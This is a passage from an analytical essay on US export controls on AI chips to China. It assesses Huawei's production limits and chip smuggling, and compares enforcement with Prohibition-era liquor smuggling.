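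Huawei's supporters have long said that the process is well under way. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a 2025 claim that Chinese chipmakers, led by Huawei, had largely overcome the American curbs. Chatham House cites the Mate 60 Pro, a phone Huawei launched in 2023 with 5G capability that American controls were supposed to deny the company.

IFP, a Washington think tank, replies that Huawei has enough customers but too little production capacity, because American and allied controls on chip-making equipment hold down its output. Losing some sales to Nvidia would therefore barely slow its growth. IFP also expects Beijing to create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does, for instance by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. Beijing's restrictions on the H20 and H200 fit that prediction.

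The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, saying that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. This is true only if the increase starts from what Huawei can make with Chinese memory alone, which Epoch AI puts at about a two-hundredth of Nvidia's 2026 output. A hundredfold increase in everything Huawei will make this year would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times Nvidia's current production. The conclusion that Huawei cannot catch up soon is sound without so extreme a comparison.

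A shortage of parts limits Huawei's output in 2026. Chinese companies already want more Ascend chips than it can make, so extra demand from the ban cannot raise this year's output. The argument that the ban helps Chinese chipmakers is stronger over a longer period. CXMT has a reason to build memory plants that it might not build if Chinese firms could buy freely from Nvidia and its suppliers, and software written for Ascend will still exist in 2030. But American policy has changed in most years since 2022, so a Chinese planner could reasonably want an independent supply even if Washington lifted the ban tomorrow.

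Prohibition created a domestic industry in this way, and within ten years it supplied most of the country's illicit spirits. The sugar and copper that moonshiners needed were legal, but American controls cover the lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory that Huawei needs.

### Eight per cent and a third

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the computing power in China. By comparison, Canada's declared exports could have supplied about 8% of illicit spirits in 1930, and only 3% to 4% of all the alcohol Americans drank if home-made beer and wine were of ordinary strength.

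This difference suggests that closing smuggling routes is more worthwhile for chips than it was for liquor. Closing the Detroit River could do little good while bootleggers could make liquor from cheap corn sugar. If enforcement had stopped all chip smuggling in 2025, China would have lost about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Huawei expects to make in 2026. Huawei had no spare memory to make up the loss.

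It also shifts attention to the data centres abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates supplied more than twice as much computing power as smugglers. If the November rule cut off all of that rented supply, the smuggled share of the remaining computing power would rise from 16% to 25% even if smuggling did not increase. An official who watched only that percentage might conclude that the ban had become leakier.

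Smuggled chips also last longer than smuggled whisky. A bottle landed at Ecorse was usually empty within weeks, so smugglers had to bring in another to keep the drinker supplied, whereas a server that reached Shenzhen in 2024 can still train models today. Better enforcement would immediately cut the flow of new chips, but the smuggled ones already in China would keep working until they broke down or became too slow to be worth the electricity.
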